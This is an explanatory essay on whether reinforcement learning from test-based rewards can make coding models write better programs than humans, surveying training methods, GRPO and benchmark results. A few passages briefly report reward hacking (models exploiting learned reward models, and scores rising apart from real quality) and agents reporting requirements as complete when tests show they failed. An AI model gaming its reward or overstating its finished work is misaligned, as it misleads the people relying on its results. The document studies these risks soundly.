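# Whether scaling can teach models to write better programs than humans, and what training signal it would take

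## How models learn to program, and the argument for going beyond humans

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Programs are text too, and over the past five years companies have trained these models to write them. A user describes a task in English or opens an existing project, and the model writes a program or changes an existing one. The models first learn from code that people wrote. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, lists as typical sources GitHub, where programmers publish their code, and Stack Overflow, where they answer one another's questions. Whether a model can then learn to write better code than any human depends largely on its later training and on what is used to score the programs it writes.

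### Pretraining on human code

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large body of human-written text and code. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token the human wrote slightly more probable. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained its early coding model Codex this way on 159 gigabytes of Python filtered from 54 million public GitHub repositories. Five years later, the core method is the same but the datasets are larger. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training data in 370 programming languages, including about 600 billion tokens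 of code arranged by repository so that the model can learn how a project's files depend on each other.

This objective does not distinguish good code from bad. If most programmers make the same mistake at a certain point, the model is trained to predict that mistake. The model also doesn't have to run any code. Jain (2026) points out in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* that models train on static source code and get little supervision about how that code behaves at run time.

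### Scoring a program by running it

One of the problems that Chen and colleagues used is a Python function named `incr_list`. It takes a list of numbers and returns the list with every number raised by one, so that `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `[2, 3, 4]`. An expert might write it like this:

```
def incr_list(l):
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

This can serve as the reference solution, a program, usually written by an expert, to compare with the model's program. Comparing their text is a poor way to judge whether the model's program is correct. A version that loops through the list looks quite different from the line above but does the same job, while a version with `i - 1` differs by one character and is wrong. When Chen and colleagues tried BLEU, a measure of text similarity, the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped so much that a higher score was poor evidence of a working program.

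Instead, they ran each program against a test suite, which pairs inputs with the outputs or behaviour that a correct program must produce. For `incr_list`, the suite could include the list above, an empty list and a list with a negative number. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A model that can see the tests could write out the expected answers, so evaluators often base the final score on hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it works.

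### Reinforcement learning

Once a script can score programs, a model can also learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning (RL). The trainer gives the model a task, such as `incr_list`, and the model writes several programs, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A script runs each program against the tests and turns the result into a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make programs like the higher-scoring ones more probable, and the process repeats with the next task.

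The reward can be very simple. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a short function that returns 1.0 if the program passes every test and 0.0 if it fails any test or runs longer than three seconds. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) studies RL for coding agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, editing files and running commands. In its experiments, the model makes eight attempts per task, and the reward is the share of tests passed. An `incr_list` that passed two tests out of three would get 0.67 under that rule and 0.0 under the textbook's.

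Both are verifiable rewards, meaning that a check computes them without relying on anyone's opinion. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, contrasts such rewards with learned evaluators. The most common learned evaluator is a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two outputs a judge would prefer. It can score qualities that no test captures, such as readability, but its scores depend on what it has learned and may drift.

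In a year-end review excerpted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy judged that RL from verifiable rewards had become the de facto new major stage of training in 2025. This training needs many tasks, and the Qwen team generated about 800,000. The team's pipeline inserts a bug into a working project and keeps the result only if the existing tests then fail, and pass again when the change is undone. The model gets a plain-language description of the bug, but not the test files that exposed it.

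The two kinds of training have different objectives. Pretraining raises log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model answers task *x* with program *y*, for programs that people wrote. RL raises the average reward *R*(*x*, *y*) over programs that the model itself writes, and the program with the highest reward may be one that no human has ever written.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) build a general argument on this difference. They argue that imitating humans is enough for competence in many fields but probably not for superhuman ability. Training on scores from human experts does not remove this limit, because a model cannot discover a better strategy if the rater fails to appreciate it. They therefore want "grounded rewards", which come from the environment and measure an action's actual consequences. One of their examples is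 AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

### Three things that "scaling" can mean

People who expect scaling to carry models past human programmers may have different quantities in mind.

The oldest meaning of scaling is a larger model with more pretraining. Gains from more parameters, data and computation are predictable, at least in how well the model predicts text. For Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the prediction error on code held out from training falls in proportion to (*N* / 5.92 × 10⁷)^−0.13, where *N* is the number of parameters, so ten times the parameters cut the error by about 26 per cent. The larger models also wrote more working programs. Given one attempt per problem, a Codex with 300 million parameters solved 13.2 per cent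 of HumanEval and one with 12 billion solved 28.8 per cent. (Models have since passed 95 per cent, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*.) The error curve, however, measures only how well a model predicts what a human would have written.

Scaling RL means training on more tasks, with more attempts at each and more updates, without requiring a larger model. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them at each step. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* credits its results to the scale of "agentic training" more than to model size alone. That phrase covers both RL and further prediction training on records of agents at work, so the claim does not show how much RL contributed.

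Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, for example on long reasoning or many attempts, without changing its parameters. Codex's score on HumanEval rose from 28.8 per cent to 70.2 per cent when Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem instead of one and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, Codex solved one HumanEval problem, writing a function to undo a simple scrambling of letters, about once in 200 tries. By the formula, 100 tries give a 39 per cent chance of at least one success.

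Generating many programs is much more useful when there is a reliable way to pick out a correct one. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs per problem with a version of Codex that had extra training on correct functions. It solved 77.5 per cent of the problems when tests were used to pick the program, but only 44.5 per cent when the researchers took the program to which the model had given the highest average probability. The same reliable judgments could also be used as rewards in training, so that the model succeeds more often on problems it rarely solves.

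### Asking for better software, and training on the result

A test suite can check whether `incr_list` is correct. It gives the same score of 1.0 to the one-line version and to a version that is a hundred times slower but finishes within the time limit, so training on that score favours neither. A natural proposal is to score more than correctness. Developers would give the model existing software, ask it to make the software faster, more secure and easier to use, measure how well it does, and train it on the result. The hope is that, with enough scaling, the model will write software that the best human programmers could not.

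"Make this faster, safer and easier to use" is a general instruction, meaning a request for a better program, naming the qualities wanted but no test for them. One of its two uses is as a prompt to a model whose training is over. Willison (2025) described a trial in which Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote some code and was then told to "write better code". Claude turned to optimisations such as compiling the slow parts, and sometimes introduced new bugs. In his view, asking for better code works because the model treats each prompt as a new problem that includes a copy of the conversation so far. The parameters do not change, so the next user starts with the same model.

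When the instruction is used as a training objective, it accompanies thousands of tasks, every result is scored, and the model's parameters change. The instruction doesn't provide the scores, so someone has to supply a function that takes a program and returns a number. That number could be based on the program's running time, its performance under a simulated attack, users' responses, or another model's judgment.

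Silver and Sutton sketch how a broad goal might become such a function. A neural network takes the user's goal and signals from the environment and outputs a single number. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's reports of satisfaction would correct the combination over time. For software, the signals could be run time, the number of successful attacks and the minutes users need to finish a job. A person or some form of feedback would still have to determine how much weight a security hole gets relative to run time.

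Much of the confidence in this approach comes from board games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the program AlphaZero started from random play, with the rules and no human games, and within 24 hours of training it played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. Programs could surpass humans at chess and Go because the rules score every finished game exactly and with little computation (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), so a program can play against itself as often as its computers allow and learn from each result. No single rule scores software this way, since a program can pass its tests and still be slow, insecure or confusing to its users, and fixing one of these problems can worsen another. In 2024 Karpathy similarly wrote, in a passage that Willison reproduced, that it is hard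 to find an equivalent of winning the game for open-ended tasks.

### The argument in five premises

To get from the proposal to programs better than any human's, all of the following have to hold.

1. The model sometimes produces a program better than the best human one. "Sometimes" may be seldom, but it cannot be never, because RL strengthens attempts that the model makes and has nothing to strengthen if the good one does not occur. Suppose that one attempt in 200 beats the human program. With eight attempts per task, about 4 per cent of the groups will contain such a program. At one in a million, practically none will.

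2. Something can recognise that the program is better. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, goes as far as to claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists what a good check needs: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, the check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and it ranks solutions by how good they are. Karpathy's conditions, which Willison (2025) quoted, are looser: a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get a reward. For beating humans, ranking matters a good deal. If the human's program already passes every test, a pass-or-fail check cannot register an improvement on it.

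3. Training on that judgment makes such programs usual. Someone who wants a single excellent program can do without this premise, by sampling thousands of programs and keeping the best. Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve in roughly these terms, as a clever form of guess-and-check that may aim at one valuable problem and nothing else. The premise is about what the model does by habit: after training, an ordinary attempt at an ordinary task should come out better than the expert's program.

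4. Score and real quality keep rising together. The reward stands in for quality, and the two can rise together for a while and then part. The familiar way for this to happen is reward hacking, getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The premise has to survive scaling in particular, because more RL also means more chances to find whatever gap there is between the score and the thing itself.

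5. Gains on what is measured carry over to what is not. No score covers everything that people want from software. A program that has become faster on the inputs that the trainers timed should be faster on the inputs that users bring, and a model trained for speed and security should not start writing code that nobody can maintain. This can go wrong even with an honest score: the run time really is lower, and the next programmer who has to change the code cannot follow it.

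## What counts as a better program than a human's

The first premise requires a program better than the best human one. Testing it means choosing the person, the time each side gets, the task and the score. Let *S*(*p*) be the score of program *p*, *h*(*T*) the best program a given person can write in time *T*, and *m*(*B*) the program a model writes with a budget *B* of time and computation. The model has beaten the person if *S*(*m*(*B*)) > *S*(*h*(*T*)). The same model can pass or fail this test depending on these choices.

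It matters which human a model is compared with, because a model can be far above the median and still below the best. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, an OpenAI system came in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In 2025, only five of the 330 human contestants finished ahead of it. The median contestant is also much better at such problems than the median working programmer, so even "better than the average human" is ambiguous unless the group is specified.

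The comparison depends on the time limit because people keep improving their programs. A person can always go back to an earlier version, so *S*(*h*(*T*)) never falls as *T* grows, and a model that wins when both sides have seven hours may lose to the same person given a month. With no time limit, the model would have to beat the best program anyone could ever write, which nobody can measure directly. The model can also make many attempts in parallel, so seven hours on the clock may include thousands of hours of computation.

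The task may be writing one program or doing a programmer's whole job, which includes finding out what people want, changing code that others wrote, checking the result and handing it over. A contest problem comes with a complete statement, and the work ends once the program is scored. Software that other people depend on also has to keep working in situations that no task statement lists.

It also matters whether the claim is about the best of many attempts, which is enough for the first premise, or about a typical attempt, which the third premise requires.

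### Contests against the best programmers

Given the same amount of time, models have beaten the best human programmers in the AtCoder World Tour Finals. AtCoder runs programming contests online, and its annual finals in Tokyo bring together about a dozen of the world's strongest contestants. In the heuristic division, contestants try to get the highest score they can on an open-ended optimisation problem. In the algorithm division, they write programs that efficiently compute exact answers to hard mathematical problems.

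OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division in 2025. The model worked for ten hours without human help, under the same conditions as the twelve human finalists. It led for much of the contest until the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it, and it finished second, ahead of the other eleven humans. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

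In July 2026 OpenAI's system won both divisions. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem they expected to help the humans, but the system still won by a wide margin. Dębiak told Understanding AI that humans would probably need at least a few more days of work to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. If he is right, the system's clear win at equal time might have been a draw if the same people had had another week.

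The algorithm contest lasted seven hours and had five problems. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. It solved three problems quickly but needed several attempts at each of the other two, solving one after about three hours and the other later. All the humans failed to solve that last problem and one of the three that the system had solved quickly. Dębiak described the problems in this division as very heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, which is close to the reverse of much everyday programming.

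Both sides had the same amount of time, but they may not have had comparable computation. Borys Minaiev, a former contest champion who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, said during the broadcast that the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness. The harness, which is software that runs the model's commands and manages its attempts, increased the computation the model used during the contest. The system had no internet access. The Decoder doesn't report how much computation the system used, so it isn't clear how much the win cost or how many attempts it took.

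More is known about the cost of an earlier win. ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour event with 804 human entrants. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, puts the cost at about $1,300, mostly in fees for the two existing models behind the agent, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The task was to plan production in a simulated hierarchy of machines. ALE-Agent estimated how useful machines would be before building them, which helped it avoid plans that looked good early and then stalled. The contest's designers had not anticipated this approach. The field was larger than in Tokyo and presumably weaker on average, but it included yosupo, one of AtCoder's strongest contestants, who stayed close to ALE-Agent until the final stage.

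So the first premise already holds against some of the best programmers alive, on closed tasks with a fixed number of hours. The contests don't show what the same people would write with more time. Their scores also don't measure other qualities, such as whether another programmer could maintain the winning entry.

### Beating code that experts published

Researchers may spend months on the code behind a paper, so it looks like a harder target than a contest entry. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against such code. In the first FrontierCS, from 2025, agents wrote one program for each problem statement and performed below the top human experts. For the new version, the team took the code that accompanied a paper, deleted the part that implements the paper's contribution, and told an agent to write a replacement that beats the deleted code, which serves as the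 reference solution.

One of the papers presents SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster by computing some of the work exactly and estimating the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the routines that decide what to compute exactly and left the program that calls them. The agent then had five hours and no internet access. It could submit a version at any time and get a score on a development set of workloads. At the end it chose one version, which the judge ran on workloads the agent had never seen.

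The benchmark has 48 tasks in 13 fields, from databases to robotics. All but one come from code repositories, a few of which supplied more than one task. The exception is an original code-breaking challenge. Twelve agents tried each task once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 tasks (58 per cent), and every other agent passed fewer than half. On 16 tasks, no agent passed.

To pass, a program has to meet a threshold on every metric and every hidden workload. The researchers derived these thresholds from the results of the authors' code. For SVG-EAR, the new version must be at least 4 per cent faster, but its image quality may be slightly lower, by up to 0.25 decibels on one of the measures. Some runs in the benchmark therefore passed with an overall score no higher than the authors'. But a version of SVG-EAR by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed because the quality of two clips fell outside the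 limits, even though it was faster on every clip and more accurate on average. Many users would probably still prefer it to the authors' version.

The comparison also depends on how good the researchers' code was. Researchers publish code to show that an idea works, and once it does, they have little reason to make the code as efficient as possible. One task concerns QuarterPIR, a method for looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it is. In the published version, every reply carried values that the client rarely needed. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 made every lookup smaller by replacing these values with two checksums, the same construction that lets some disk arrays recover from two failed disks. Most of the dozen agents found some way to beat the published program within five hours, so it was probably some distance from the best that people could have written.

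The agents also started with much of the work done, because the researchers had already found the problem, shown that a solution was possible and written the surrounding code. A model may even have seen the paper or its code in pretraining, and cutting off the internet doesn't remove what it learned. However, the attempts were cheap, at roughly $17 to $40 per run for the leading models, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*.

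The program with the highest benchmark score isn't always the better one for every user, as a task about network hardware shows. A switch has to decide which waiting packet to send next, and the system BBQ makes this decision with a circuit that keeps counts of the packets in a tree. Opus 5.5 moved all the counts from memory into registers, which the circuit can reach faster. Its design had the shortest clock period and the highest score. But it was also the largest of the passing circuits on the biggest tree in the test, and it can't handle trees as large as those BBQ was designed for. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's model, found a smaller speed-up that kept the original memory layout and roughly the original size. The benchmark's score doesn't account for circuit size, and which circuit is better depends on whether the buyer needs the larger trees.

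EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) reports that in a late 2026 test of 100 scientific coding tasks, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the expert reference on 86 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81. Each agent started from a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it using development data, and hidden tests decided the final score. Opus 5.5 won by more than five points on 72 tasks, so few of its wins were near ties. But each agent tried each task only once. EconoTimes also doesn't name the study or explain who wrote the references and how long they took, so the 86 wins could be over specialists' best work or over competent solutions that nobody had tried hard to improve.

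*ScienceIDE-Hard*, part of *ScienceIDE* (2026), has 85 tasks that involve repairing or implementing parts of scientific programs with ten thousand to a hundred thousand lines of code. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, solving 67.1 per cent within an hour. This is lower than the 86 per cent for beating an expert, even though these tasks require only a correct change. The difference in time is one likely reason. Another is that an agent improving a working program can go back to it if a change fails, and every small gain counts, while an agent making a repair gets no credit until the repair is right.

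### Production systems as the human baseline

Software that companies run every day should be harder to beat than a research prototype. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents built with established systems and published training recipes on six tasks in building AI. Each agent started from a minimal program, had no internet access and worked for 4 to 12 hours, depending on the task. The researchers then ran its system and the human-built one on the same hardware. Opus 5.5 got the following results.

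| Task | Human-built baseline | Measure | Opus 5.5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | OLMo 2 recipe | Prediction error (perplexity; lower is better) | 12.77 | 14.17 |
| Prepare a small model for a fixed RL stage | PRISM data mixture | Accuracy after RL | 0.319 | 0.175 |
| Train a coding agent with RL | Miles | Share of tasks solved | 0.533 | 0.539 |
| Serve a large model to users | SGLang | Simulated income per GPU-hour (US$) | 11.52 | 8.18 |
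| Build a harness for coding agents | Claude Code | Average task score | 0.468 | 0.438 |
| Share a cluster among 28 models | Dynamo | Requests served on time and completed | 0.510 | 0.460 |

The small gap on the third task is within the noise, so Opus 5.5 won five comparisons and tied one. Zhou and colleagues also averaged the ratios of agent performance to baseline performance, so 1 means parity with the human-built systems. Opus 5.5 reached 1.25, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Six of the eleven scored zero on the serving task.

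These baselines are serious software, but no team of engineers was given the same 12 hours to optimise for the same score. SGLang, for instance, serves many different models, while the agent had to serve one model to one kind of user. An engineer who knew that in advance could have specialised the system too. In the baseline training run, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) fell to zero only over the last 1.3 per cent of training, while Opus 5.5 spread the decline over the last 40 per cent. People planning a 12-hour run from scratch might well have changed the baseline's schedule too.

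Some of the margins are also thin. The harness that Opus 5.5 built did worse than Claude Code at writing fast low-level code and came out ahead because it fixed three bugs in six attempts, while Claude Code fixed two. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the serving task with Opus 5.5 at four lower reasoning-effort settings, its software beat SGLang in two of the four runs. One model can therefore take half a day to build specialised software that outperforms general-purpose software from expert teams, though not every time.

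### Whole jobs

In all of these comparisons, the agent knew what to build and how it would be scored. A working programmer often has to infer a lot from a short request. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had practising engineers write 100 such requests for projects they knew well. The median request is 148 words, and the median solution written by the request's author changes 471 lines of code. A typical task has about ten weighted criteria, most of them automatic checks of what the program does.

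The score is the weighted sum of the criteria met, with two exceptions. If the change fails a check that the author marked as essential, the score is capped, for example at 0.60. If it breaks a rule that a project's maintainer would never waive, such as leaving the existing tests alone, the score is zero. Every agent made five attempts at each task. Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7 per cent. But only 26.6 per cent of Opus 5.5's attempts and 23.4 per cent of Astra's earned full credit.

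The two models also differed in reliability. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only 9. Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and on all five attempts for 15. Someone who can check several versions and keep the best would prefer Opus 5.5, while someone who will use a single attempt without checking it might prefer Astra. Neither model comes close to earning full credit on these tasks most of the time.

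Two features of the benchmark make it a poor measure of how models compare with people. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the low success rates partly reflect the selection. The only human solution to each task is by the engineer who wrote the task, and it always gets full marks because the researchers rejected any task where it didn't. Nobody gave the 148-word request to a second engineer who had never seen the project. That engineer would probably have missed some of the criteria too.

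*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) also tests whether the agent can find out the requirements. It simulates a software company with 26 colleagues, each with a limited area of knowledge. The agent gets a brief handoff note and has to ask questions, search workplace records and resolve contradictions before making the change. On average, the necessary facts are spread across six colleagues, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026). Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the two best of eleven models, passed about 63 per cent of the tests for the requested changes, but fully completed 7 and 8 of the 101 assignments, respectively.

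Agents have difficulty with changes that span several projects, even when the changes come from real development records. *WideSWE* (2026) has 120 tasks in which a feature or fix requires coordinated edits in more than one repository. The best of seven agents completed 42.5 per cent of them. The agents overlooked some of the necessary changes, and recognised that others were needed but did not finish them.

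### How a model can win the contest and not finish the job

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose an assignment has six independent parts and an agent gets each right with probability 0.63. On average, a score that counts parts will be 63 per cent, but a score that counts only completed assignments will be 0.63⁶, or about 6 per cent, for the same work. In a contest, a contestant only has to do better than the others. None of the human finalists at AtCoder solved all five algorithm problems, so they would all have received zero on an all-or-nothing score, although they are among the best programmers in the world.

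For this reason, the 7 or 8 completed assignments in *SWE-CoWork* don't by themselves show that the models perform worse than people. To show that, we would need the completion rate of human engineers given the same note and the same simulated colleagues. The figures are a reason not to use an agent's work without checking it.

The arithmetic doesn't explain everything. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, its share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points. If an assignment had six independent parts, raising the chance of getting each one right from 0.63 to 0.79 would lift the completion rate from 6 per cent to 24. The actual completion rate did not change, and the agent still missed something in nearly every assignment.

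Xuan found that Opus 5.5 addressed 93 per cent of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64 per cent of the requirements that colleagues held. If a colleague put off answering, the agent often did not ask again. Agents also sometimes implemented only part of a requirement they had obtained, and 31 per cent of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests. In *Take It From Here* (2026), a study of agents that take over existing projects, agents that had the correct requirements usually produced software that built and still did everything it did before, but the requested changes often failed. Stating every requirement would therefore remove one obstacle, but the agent would still have to keep track of many small obligations and check each one.

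Coordinating several agents adds difficulties. In January 2026 *CooperBench* (2026) reported that two agents working together on two features succeeded only 25 per cent of the time, about half the rate of one agent that built both. Those agents used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old models. In a newer experiment, Zhou and colleagues repeated their serving task but required the main agent to delegate work to helpers. The income that Opus 5.5's system earned rose from 7.31 to 10.32 dollars per GPU-hour, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 9.70 to 2.09. Opus 5.5 gave its helpers their own processors to test on. GPT-6.1 Sol kept the processors to itself and handed out small patches, and it never replaced the slow starting design, which it had replaced when working alone. There was only one run of each kind, but the results suggest that how an agent divides the work can matter more than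 how many helpers it has.

Models can sometimes do real company work. The data company Snowflake tested agents on 65 changes that its engineers had already made, most of them in a codebase of 43 million lines. Each agent received a written description of what to build, and hidden tests checked whether it had succeeded. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that the best agent solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three tries. That agent used Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of the model that completed 7 of 101 assignments in *SWE-CoWork*. Snowflake ran the test itself, partly to evaluate its own product, and counting one success in three tries is generous, but the counting rule alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Snowflake's test also differed in that agents did not have to collect the requirements from colleagues, and Snowflake did not select for changes that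 models failed at.

On the tasks where models beat strong humans, the agent could also find out how well it was doing while it worked. OpenAI's system at AtCoder could try a hard problem again after a failed attempt. *FrontierCS 2* gave every submitted version a development score, and *Singularity-Bench* let agents time their own systems. *SWE-CoWork*, by contrast, kept its tests private, and the agents were wrong about nearly a third of the requirements they believed they had met. These benchmarks differ in too many ways to prove that feedback is the cause, but the pattern fits the second premise, that something has to recognise a better program.

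## Test suites as a reward for correctness

Masud and colleagues concluded from their survey that running the code gives the most faithful reward for writing programs from a description, wherever a compiler or tests are available. The reward can be pass-or-fail, like the textbook's, or fractional, with credit for the share of tests passed.

### How a pass changes the model

One widely used algorithm for learning from such rewards is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Each attempt gets a reward *r*, and the algorithm turns that reward into an advantage:

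*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the passing attempts and lowers it for every token in the failing ones, in proportion to the advantage. A cap on each update keeps the model from changing too much at once.

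| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a routine one. But if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. When all eight fail, this is true even if one of them nearly passed.

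This is one reason why RL works mainly on tasks that the model can already solve occasionally, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026), a paper on models trained at NVIDIA. Another difficulty it describes is that the model's attempts ran to as many as 255,000 tokens, with a single reward at the end. GRPO can't tell which of those tokens earned the reward, so if an attempt wanders for a long time before it finds the solution, the wandering becomes more probable too.

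### Credit for passing some of the tests

Under the fractional rule, a model can learn from groups in which every attempt fails, because an attempt that passes 15 of 20 tests scores higher than one that passes 3. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that far fewer groups gave the model nothing to learn from under this rule, but that the model solved fewer contest problems than one trained on pass or fail.

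They trace the problem to the large number of easy tests. On 53 per cent of the problems in one training set, their starting model already passed more than 90 per cent of the tests at least 80 per cent of the time. For example, a suite might have 18 easy tests and two hard ones that require an efficient algorithm. A program with the wrong algorithm passes only the easy tests and scores 0.90. Another program has the right algorithm but a small bug, so it passes both hard tests, fails four easy ones and scores 0.80. The fractional rule therefore pushes the model towards the wrong algorithm, while a pass-or-fail rule gives both programs zero and favours neither.

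Wang and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to tests that resemble many others in difficulty and more to tests that the model rarely passes. They also kept a separate reward for passing the whole suite. The combination raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by up to 8.83 percentage points over the methods they compared it with. Partial credit can therefore help, but someone has to choose how to weight the tests, and equal weights are a poor choice.

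### From CodeRL to reasoning models

Researchers used test results as rewards before today's reasoning models existed. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a program −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test and +1.0 if it passed them all. It then subtracted a baseline, the reward for the program the model wrote by always choosing the most probable token. This baseline plays the same role as the group mean in GRPO. Without it, the model did worse, probably because nearly every attempt failed and so received a negative reward. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the test result and gave each token its own weight.

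The resulting model had 770 million parameters and solved 2.69 per cent of the problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems, on its first attempt. That was a record at the time, beating the 1.82 per cent solved by a model with 6 billion parameters. Le and colleagues also built a procedure in which the trained model repaired failed programs and rewrote parts of promising ones. Test-based RL therefore worked in 2022, but it started from a very low baseline and relied on a good deal of human design.

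DeepSeek removed much of that design. Its model R1-Zero went from pretraining to RL without training on worked solutions in between. It got rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Over 10,400 updates its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, though nobody had shown it how. On Codeforces, a programming contest website, it reached a rating of 1444, better than about 80 per cent of participants. R1, which had further stages of training, some on written examples, reached 2029, better than about 96 per cent.

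Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit such reward models during long training runs. But running the tests of a real software project takes so long that the team did little large-scale RL on software engineering, and R1 improved much less there than on contest problems.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares general RL with strategies people built for contests. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI created o1-ioi by giving its reasoning model o1 extra RL on programming and an elaborate selection procedure.

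1. It split each problem into its scored subtasks and wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. It generated test inputs and grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs.
3. It ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests.
4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The system scored 213 of 600 points. Fifty randomly chosen submissions would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. When the system was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, just above the gold-medal threshold. The model could write much better programs than the ones the system submitted, but the selection procedure often failed to pick them.

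OpenAI later ran o3, a model trained with more RL, on the same problems. It scored 396 with 50 submissions and without the contest-specific procedure. The researchers sampled 1,024 attempts and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. During its reasoning, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' results on small inputs. It learned to do this in training, and the check resembles part of what people had built by hand for o1-ioi.

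This is good evidence that general RL can make a hand-built strategy unnecessary, but it was not a controlled experiment, because o3 also had newer training data and OpenAI did not say how much more computation it had used. The pattern continued in 2025, when OpenAI entered the Olympiad with general reasoning models and did not train one for the contest, according to The Decoder.

Ficek and colleagues got a different result in 2026. Their smaller model started at 130 points on the 2025 Olympiad. Training on solutions written by a stronger model raised its score to 280, and RL on test results raised it only to 291. A hand-built strategy then raised it to 468, above the gold threshold. In each of five rounds, the model wrote up to 200 programs, a script submitted ten that differed from one another, and the model saw the scores before the next round.

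The gain from RL may have been small more because the run was short than because of the method. The version they chose had gone through 39 updates of 1,024 attempts each, or about 40,000 attempts. R1-Zero had made about 5.3 million, counting mathematics and other subjects. When a model has had less RL, a good strategy during the contest still matters a great deal. A larger NVIDIA model with such a strategy scored 535.4 on the 2026 Olympiad problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. NVIDIA ran it during the contest under the same limits on time and submissions, but the organisers did not supervise the run.

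All of these systems rely on tests whose results are nearly always right. Contest organisers put a lot of work into their tests, and most software has no comparable tests.

### What a weak suite rewards

A test suite can pass an incorrect program (a false pass) or fail a correct one (a false failure).

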